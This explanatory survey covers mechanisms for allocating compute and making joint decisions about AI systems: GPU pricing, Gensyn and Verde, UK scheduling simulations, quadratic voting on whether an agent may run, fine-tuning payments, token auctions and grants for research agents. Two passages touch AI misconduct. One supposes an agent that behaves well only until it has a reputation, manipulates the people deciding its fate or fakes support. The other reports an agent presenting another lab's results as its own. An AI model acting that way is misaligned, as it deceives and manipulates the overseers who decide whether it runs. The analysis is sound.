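With a posted price, the operator sets a price and users buy as much as they want. The earlier example of three teams sharing 12 GPU-hours can be used to compare this with the other rules. The teams' marginal values are 10, 8 and 6, each minus the hours that team already has.

| Rule | What a team sends | Hours for teams 1, 2 and 3 | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
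| Demand-and-price game, in equilibrium | A request and a price | 6, 4, 2 | 76 |
| Posted price of 4 | An order | 6, 4, 2 | 76 |
| Posted price of 3 | An order | 7, 5, 0 if team 3 comes last | 73 |
| Posted price of 5 | An order | 5, 3, 1 | 62.5 |
| Equal shares | Nothing | 4, 4, 4 | 72 |
| Free, first come first served | A request | Depends on the order | 48 to 64 |

Under a posted price, each team's best order depends only on its own valuation, and the operator can fill the orders in one round. The message game needs many rounds and may not converge, but its operator doesn't have to know that the right price is 4. A posted price that is too high is worse here than one that is too low, because it leaves three hours unused. Equal shares do fairly well because the teams have similar needs.

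With a fixed price, the operator can also pay each team the refund of 16 described earlier without affecting what anyone orders. The budget balances if all 12 hours sell.

### A price that rises with load

Gensyn, a network on which owners rent out their machines for machine learning, has a 2025 design that adjusts the price automatically. Computing time is perishable, since nobody can sell an hour once it has passed, so the design sells it hour by hour:

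1. Each provider registers a machine, the number of hours it is free, and the lowest hourly price it will accept. Similar machines form a tier with its own price.
2. The network divides the number of machines that users want by the number available at a floor price. If this ratio, the load, is one or less, users pay the floor price. Above one, the price rises with the load.
3. Users see the price and decide whether to submit a job and for how many hours.
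4. Each job goes to the cheapest machine that is free for long enough.

Suppose the floor price is $2, 100 machines are available at that price, and each extra dollar attracts 40 more. Users want 250 machines minus 50 for each dollar of the price. If the price equals the floor price times the load, it settles at $2.50, where users want 125 machines and the load is 1.25. No other price fits the rule, because a higher price would reduce demand and therefore the load.

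But providers offer only 120 machines at $2.50, so five users go without. If the price instead rises by $4 for each unit of load above one, it settles at $2.67, where users want 117 machines and providers offer 127. Supply equals demand at $2.56, so the steeper rule prevents the shortage but loses a few worthwhile jobs.

The first version of the design gives a condition meant to rule out shortages, but the gentler rule satisfies it in this example. A later version corrects the condition. The corrected condition requires the price here to rise by at least $2.50 per unit of load, and the gentler rule raises it by less.

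### From a shared pool to a second price

The two versions also pay providers differently. Suppose the posted price is $2.50 and three machines are available.

| Machine | Free for | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 hours | $1.00 |
| B | 8 hours | $1.50 |
| C | 6 hours | $2.20 |

In the first version, each working provider gets its stated cost plus an equal share of a pool made up of the differences between the posted price and the stated costs. If B and C are both working, the pool is $1.30 an hour and each gets $0.65 on top of its stated cost, for a total of $2.15 for B and $2.85 for C. Providers that register early share in more of these differences, which encourages early registration.

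B could do better by claiming a cost of $2.00. The pool would shrink to $0.80, but B would get $2.40. A provider keeps half of any exaggeration when there are two providers, and 99% when there are 100. The first version's claim that honesty is optimal therefore depends on the assumption that providers expect to lose enough work by exaggerating to outweigh the gain. This is hard to believe when demand is high, because every machine below the posted price gets work at once.

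The later version uses a second-price rule. The cheapest suitable machine gets the job, and its owner receives the next-lowest cost among suitable machines. The owner receives the posted price if that is lower or if there is no other suitable machine. For a five-hour job, A is not free for long enough, so B gets the job at $2.20 an hour. B's claimed cost affects only whether it wins, so reporting its true cost is a dominant strategy for that job. The payment never exceeds the posted price, so the network does not run a deficit if users pay that price.

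The proof assumes that providers consider only the current job. B gains $3.50 from the five-hour job. If B knew that a seven-hour job only it could do was coming in the next hour, it could overstate its cost now, lose the five-hour job and earn $7 from the later one. Honesty about availability also depends on a penalty for machines that stop early, and the proof assumes that the network always detects them.

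Truthfulness reduces the number of jobs the network can complete. If a seven-hour job arrives right after the five-hour one, B is already busy and no other machine can do it. Giving the first job to C, the machine with the shortest sufficient availability, would have let both jobs finish. But B could then get the first job by falsely reporting that it is free for only five hours. In the worst case, choosing the cheapest machine completes half as many jobs as choosing the one with the shortest sufficient availability. The two rules do equally well when machines that are free for longer also cost more.

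These results measure how many jobs are completed, regardless of what each is worth. A job worth ten times the posted price has no priority over one worth barely more than the price, whereas VCG would compare their values.

### Checking that a machine did the work

A provider could accept a job and return a made-up result. The Gensyn design relies on Verde, a 2025 protocol by Arasu Arun and co-authors, in which several providers run the same program. If their results differ, a referee finds the first step where they disagree and works out who was right about that step, so it does not have to repeat the whole job. The user gets a correct result if at least one provider is honest.

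This works only if different machines produce exactly the same digits, so Verde includes versions of common machine-learning operations that are reproducible across hardware. At least two providers must also do the same work, and they could agree on a false answer, as with Parkes and Shneidman's duplicated calculations.

A correct result does not prove that the machine was busy the whole time. Users may overestimate how long a job will take, and the provider gets paid for all the hours they requested. In an extension of the design, several providers quote a finishing time, and the one with the earliest quote gets the job and loses its deposit if it finishes late. Providers would need to predict running times accurately, which users find difficult.

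So far, only proofs support the design. Its designers list simulations, and measurements of how much the checking slows jobs down, as future work.

### How well simple schedulers do

Zachariadis and colleagues studied shared research computing in the United Kingdom, which is moving from separate clusters to a national federation. They interviewed staff at seven organisations between February and June 2026 and surveyed ten people, mostly cluster staff, funders and policymakers. Operators said they record the hours users reserve but rarely know how much useful work the machines do. No UK operator could release suitable job records in time, so their simulations use records from Anvil, a cluster at Purdue University in Indiana.

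Anvil was only about a quarter full in the real records, and every scheduling rule filled it equally, so the researchers generated busier artificial workloads with similar jobs. They compared simple rules with the best schedule a solver could find when given every job in advance. "Slowdown" in the table is the time from submission to completion divided by the running time.

| Rule | Average wait (minutes) | Average slowdown | Gap in slowdown between accounts |
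|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | 83.5 | 1.76 | 17.4 |
| First come, first served | 112.7 | 4.11 | 102.1 |
| Priority by job size | 81.1 | 1.86 | 17.4 |
| Tuned priority weights | 82.8 | 2.05 | 24.1 |

The simple rules can beat the full-information schedule on average wait because the solver minimised a weighted measure of delay instead. Zachariadis and colleagues conclude that operators should tune their present schedulers rather than replace them. There is a good case for keeping them but a weaker one for tuning, since the plain size rule did slightly better than the tuned one on all three measures. The figures also come from a single artificial workload.

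Simple scheduling rules did much worse when jobs had deadlines and different scientific values. The full-information schedule finished all 500 jobs on time, for a total value of 2,388. The simple rules finished about 340 on time, for total values between 1,552 and 1,612. Zachariadis and colleagues use this result to argue for a trial of schedulers that take value into account.

A rule that gave priority to valuable jobs finished 339 on time, two fewer than first come, first served. The full-information schedule was also based on when future jobs would arrive and exactly how long they would run. An auction or message game that asks users for their values would not supply that information.

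### When clusters share their queues

A federation lets jobs move from a busy cluster to a quiet one. Zachariadis and colleagues compare unmanaged movement to road traffic, where drivers who each choose the fastest route can make everyone's journey slower. They simulated a quiet cluster and a busy one for 30 days.

| Rule for moving jobs | Average wait (minutes) | Jobs moved to the quiet cluster | Jobs moved to the busy cluster |
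|---|---|---|---|
| No movement | 127.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Go wherever the job should finish first | 4.0 | 13,402 | 5,974 |
| The same, with a delay added for moving | 18.9 | 22,466 | 739 |
| Move only if the receiver has spare capacity | 9.0 | 8,751 | 1,748 |

Unmanaged movement gives by far the shortest average wait. Zachariadis and colleagues worry that it harms the receiving cluster's existing users, but acknowledge that they did not measure this directly. With an average wait of four minutes, serious harm to most users is unlikely, though a few could still wait a long time.

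The better evidence for managing transfers comes from two equally busy clusters, only one of which had GPUs. When jobs could move only if doing so saved a minimum amount of time, the average wait was 1.0 minutes instead of 1.3, and transfers fell from 23,564 to 12,639. The difference in waiting time is small and comes from a single run.

Owners may also care less about the average wait than about their own users' waits. If a quiet cluster's users wait longer after it joins the federation, its owner has a reason to leave, even if the average wait falls. This is the individual-rationality problem again, and a federation without payments has no obvious way to compensate the owner.

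## Joint decisions about how a shared AI system runs

A decision to switch on an AI agent, or to train a model to be more cautious, affects everyone involved at once, whereas GPU-hours can be divided among them. The system's behaviour is therefore a public good for people who like it and a public bad for people who don't.

### Quadratic funding

In 2019 Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed a way to pay for public goods called *quadratic funding*. If people contribute c₁, c₂ and so on, the project receives

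(√c₁ + √c₂ + …)².

This exceeds the sum of the contributions whenever more than one person pays, and a matching pool supplies the difference.

The formula removes the incentive to free ride. Three identical teams with an A of 22 stopped at five units of training when each bought units at the full price of 12. Under quadratic funding, each team contributes 12, and the project receives (3√12)² = 108, which buys the optimal nine units. An extra 1 from any team adds about 3 to the fund, so a unit costs that team 4 instead of 12, which equals the team's marginal value at nine units. In general, each contributor's price is the cost of a unit times that contributor's share of the sum of square roots. The shares add up to one, so the prices add up to the cost, as Lindahl prices do.

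However, the teams pay only 36 of the 108, so somebody else has to put the other 72 into the pool. A team that wants less training also has no way to object, because it cannot contribute a negative amount.

### Paying to run an agent or to stop it

Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, adapt the formula to decide whether an AI agent may operate, and they let people pay against it. Each period works as follows:

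1. An outside authority certifies a safety limit on the agent's compute, and the company that deploys the agent posts a bond.
2. People pay to support or to oppose the agent's operation, in a currency that is separate from compute. The agent itself has none.
3. At the deadline, the mechanism adds up the square roots of the payments on each side and squares each sum.
4. The agent may run if it is certified as safe, the supporters' score reaches a quorum, and their lead over the objectors reaches a threshold. The designer can set a lower threshold for an agent that is already running, so that small changes in support do not switch it on and off.
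5. An agent that may run receives more compute the larger the lead, up to the outside limit. A signed licence tells the chip how much it may use, and the chip stops when the allowance runs out or the licence expires.
6. If the agent runs, the mechanism spends the payments. If not, everyone gets a refund and a bonus, which is larger for people who paid early. If the agent runs and an audit confirms that it caused harm, the bond goes to the objectors it harmed.

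In Chandra and colleagues' example, five supporters pay 4 each and one objector pays 36. The supporters score (5 × √4)² = 100 and the objector scores 36. With a threshold of 64 or less and a quorum of 100 or less, the agent runs, even though its supporters paid 20 in total and the objector paid 36.

The formula is meant to let broad support outweigh concentrated wealth. But if the payments reflect what the decision is worth to each person, running the agent creates benefits of 20 and harm of 36. The objector could pay each supporter 5 to leave the agent off, and all six would be better off. Quadratic funding is efficient because contributors choose a funding level and the pool matches their money. That argument doesn't apply here, because the formula only scores two sides of a yes-or-no decision. The formula could still be defended on the grounds that 36 may mean less to a rich objector than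 4 does to a poor supporter. This is a reasonable view, but it means giving up quasi-linear utility as the measure of gains and losses.

### One objector with four names

The same formula makes it profitable to pose as several people. The objector can divide the 36 among several accounts without spending any more.

| Accounts | Payment from each | Objector's score | Supporters' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
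| 1 | 36 | 36 | 64 |
| 2 | 18 | 72 | 28 |
| 3 | 12 | 108 | −8 |
| 4 | 9 | 144 | −44 |

With four accounts, the objector wins by 144 to 100. Splitting a payment equally among accounts multiplies its score by the number of accounts, so the supporters would soon open second accounts too.

Chandra and colleagues assume that every participant is a verified, distinct person, and they leave protection against fake identities and collusion to other systems. Verification would stop fake identities, but the objector could still give 9 each to three friends, who would pass any identity check.

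### What the authorisation mechanism guarantees

Chandra and colleagues prove three results:

- **People pay on the right side.** Someone whom the agent harms never gains by paying to support it. A supporter never gains by paying to oppose it, provided that their payment plus the possible bonus does not exceed what the agent is worth to them. A supporter who values the agent at 4 and would get a bonus of 5 if it stayed off would rather it stayed off.
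- **Paying early is best,** as long as the others do not react to when someone pays.
- **The decision follows breadth-weighted values.** The agent runs exactly when the two scores, calculated from what people would be willing to pay, meet the quorum and the threshold.

The third result assumes that everyone knows everyone's values, and it covers only equilibria that no group could improve on by acting together. It therefore leaves out the equilibrium in which nobody pays, where a single supporter who paid 4 would score only 4. Because that equilibrium exists, the mechanism doesn't achieve full implementation.

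The proof also has a gap. It assumes that an objector who can't stop the agent loses nothing by paying in full, but under the payment rules that money is spent once the agent runs. In the example, the objector would suffer harm of 36 and lose another 36 for having objected. An objector who expects to lose would do better to pay a token amount, which is enough to qualify for compensation. The opposing score could then badly understate the opposition. Refunding the losing objectors would fix this.

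The agent may influence the people who decide its fate. It could behave well only until it has built a reputation, persuade people directly, or create the appearance of popular support. The formula rewards recruiting new supporters more than persuading existing ones to pay more. If the agent persuades its five supporters to pay 8 each instead of 4, their score doubles to 200. If it finds five more people who will pay 4, the score quadruples to 400. Basing compensation on audited harm instead of opinion limits the damage, but Chandra and colleagues do not claim that this solves the problem.

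They recommend the mechanism only where the affected people form a known group, the harm is reversible and someone can check the outcome. An agent that allocates power on a city's grid might qualify, but a consumer chatbot or a weapon would not. No one has implemented the mechanism yet.

### Training one model for several groups

People who agree to run a model may still disagree about how it should behave. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies a provider that trains one model for several groups, such as departments of a company. Each group reports its size and a *reward model*, a program that scores answers by how much the group likes them. The provider maximises the groups' total value minus a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

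Suppose the original model gives detailed answers half the time and brief ones otherwise. Group 1 has six people, who each value a detailed answer at 1 and a brief one at 0.5. Group 2 has four people, who each value a detailed answer at 0.75 and a brief one at 1. The penalty is 2.5 times the square of the gap between the probabilities of a detailed and a brief answer. If both groups report honestly, the provider trains the model to give detailed answers 60% of the time. If group 1 falsely reports that it values brief answers at 0, this rises to 75%.

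Sun and colleagues prevent this with a version of VCG that counts the training penalty as part of the harm a group does to the others.

| Group 1's report | Detailed answers | Group 1's value | Payment | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 60% | 4.80 | 0.225 | 4.575 |
| Exaggerated | 75% | 5.25 | 0.90 | 4.35 |

They prove that reporting both its preferences and its size honestly is a dominant strategy for each group, and that no honest group loses by taking part. If errors distort each score by at most ε, a group of w people can gain at most 2wε by misreporting its preferences. For example, a group of six can gain at most 0.12 when errors are at most 0.01.

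The payments in the example total only 0.25 when groups report honestly, whatever the training costs, so they cannot be relied on to cover that cost. Sun and colleagues show that if the training rule responds continuously to the reports, any other payments that keep honest reporting a dominant strategy can differ from these only by a term that does not depend on the group's own report. A provider that used this term to recover its costs could leave some groups worse off than if they had not taken part.

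Calculating the payments also takes a lot of computation, because the provider has to retrain the model once for each group, leaving that group out. With ten groups, that means ten extra training runs. The provider could instead compare versions saved during the main run, but this no longer guarantees honesty. Stopping the extra runs early preserves honesty, but the provider may end up paying some groups.

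Sun and colleagues tested the payments on Llama-2 7B with two simulated groups. In one task, the first group wanted harmless answers and the second wanted funny ones. In the other, the groups cared about the faithfulness and the quality of summaries. A group got more value from the model by exaggerating its size or its disagreement with the other group, but with the payments, honest reporting gave the highest net gain in every case. The test is a useful check that the calculation works with a real model, but it isn't evidence of how groups would behave, because the researchers chose the reports. They also picked the best of a set of blended models instead of training a new one for each report.

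### Honest feedback without payments

Most developers who train models on people's preferences do not charge those people for influence. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026), the usual training methods implicitly apply a voting rule, notably the Borda count, which no message game can implement in Nash equilibrium.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses medians rather than averages. If three groups want formality levels of 2, 5 and 9, the median is 5, and it stays at 5 if the third group claims to want 100. The average would jump from about 5 to about 36. When many features are set at once, groups can sometimes manipulate even a median, so the method is only approximately strategyproof. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a trade-off between honest reporting and the quality of the resulting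 model.

Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, criticise the median because it never gives full weight to the most accurate person. Their method gives more weight to people whose earlier reports proved correct, and they prove that honest reporting is then each person's best strategy. The method suits questions that can later be checked with sensors, such as whether a road is congested. It cannot help when some people want caution and others want humour, because neither side is wrong.

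### Bidding for influence over each word

The parties can also leave the models as they are and bargain over the text. *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2023) proposes a token auction for advertisers who share one piece of writing. A language model writes one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time, drawing each from a list of probabilities. Each advertiser supplies its own model and bids a single number. The auctioneer averages the models' probabilities, weighted by the bids, and draws the next token from the result.

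Suppose an airline's model starts an advertisement with "Fly" 80% of the time and "Stay" 20% of the time, while a hotel's model does the reverse. If the airline bids 3 and the hotel bids 1, the probability of "Fly" is ¾ × 80% + ¼ × 20% = 65%.

This rule is *monotone*, meaning that a higher bid never moves any token's probability further from the one the bidder's model gives it. Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities is not monotone. If two models both give a token a probability of 50% but disagree about the other tokens, this method can give it 56%, which neither bidder wants.

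Monotonicity makes a second-price rule possible. The computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 and writes "Fly" if the number is below the probability of "Fly". If the number is 0.5, a bid of 1 would have been enough to change the word from "Stay" to "Fly", so the airline pays 1 instead of 3. If the number is 0.1, the word would have been "Fly" even without the airline's bid, so the airline pays nothing.

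The auction is still not strategyproof, because an advertiser can gain by misreporting its model. In the two-word example, if the airline submits a model that always writes "Fly", the probability of "Fly" becomes ¾ × 100% + ¼ × 20% = 80%, exactly what the airline wants. Dütting and colleagues assume that the auctioneer knows the advertisers' true models, because they think it implausible that anyone could usefully misreport one. Long texts are harder to steer, but an advertiser could still tell its model to mention the brand more often.

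Dütting and colleagues demonstrated the auction on a modified version of Google's Bard, using bids they set themselves. An airline and a resort got sensible joint advertisements when their bids were fairly close. When two competing hotels made similar bids, the text sometimes mixed up their names and advertised a nonexistent "Gamma Resort" and "Beta Hotel".

Running every advertiser's model for every token also takes a lot of computation. *LLM-Auction* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by training one model to take the bids into account as it writes. Advertisers pay according to their own bids, so those that maximise profit have a reason to bid less than their true values.

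*Token-Level Advertising* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to strategyproofness. At each step, advertisers report how much the response would be worth to them after each possible next token. The text gradually shifts the odds towards one advertiser, and the final odds determine who gets the advertisement. Honest reporting is a dominant strategy at every step, and the expected total value is close to the maximum. In practice, a model run by the platform estimates the reports, so advertisers have to trust the platform to represent them. The tests used real search queries but simulated advertisers.

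### Grants for research agents

Research agents have made their own requests for a shared resource in a system that Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026), in *A Society of Researchers*, built and ran. The compute is a limited capacity, but the findings are a public good, because every agent can read them. The system allocates compute much as a science funder allocates money:

1. A human, called the mayor, issues a call for proposals with a topic, a budget and a time limit.
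2. Lead agents, known as principal investigators, each decide whether to submit a proposal or explain why the work is not worth doing.
3. Three AI judges score every proposal separately, on its method, its value for money and its boldness.
4. The highest-ranked proposals receive grants, and any unspent compute returns to the pool.

About 10,000 agents have taken part, submitting about 150 proposals and receiving a few tens of grants. No human intervened between the opening of a call and the first reports. When asked to improve language model training, several labs chose to study building a large model from a smaller trained one. One reported that this achieved the same quality with about 30% less compute. Other labs tested the claim and did not all agree, so the mayor opened another call to settle it.

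This is the most realistic trial of a joint allocation system for AI agents so far. It does not show that grants work better than the alternatives, because Asaria and colleagues have not yet compared them with a central planner or with unorganised agents using the same compute. They cite an earlier experiment in which 16 agents with review panels and reputations produced better findings than independent agents on the same budget.

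The system also comes with no proof that labs do best by being honest. Proposals take almost no effort to write, and labs do not pay for compute from their own budgets, so a lab has little reason to ask for less. The judges have to detect exaggeration themselves, and one small call attracted nearly 100 proposals. Agents can also take credit for others' work. One found another lab's experiment on the shared machines and cited the results as its own.

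Asaria and colleagues suggest charging for applications, limiting the number per lab, or screening proposals before the full review. A charge would give labs a reason to submit only their best ideas, but each lab would need a budget it could otherwise spend on something it values. A limit per lab would work only if a lab could not register as several labs.
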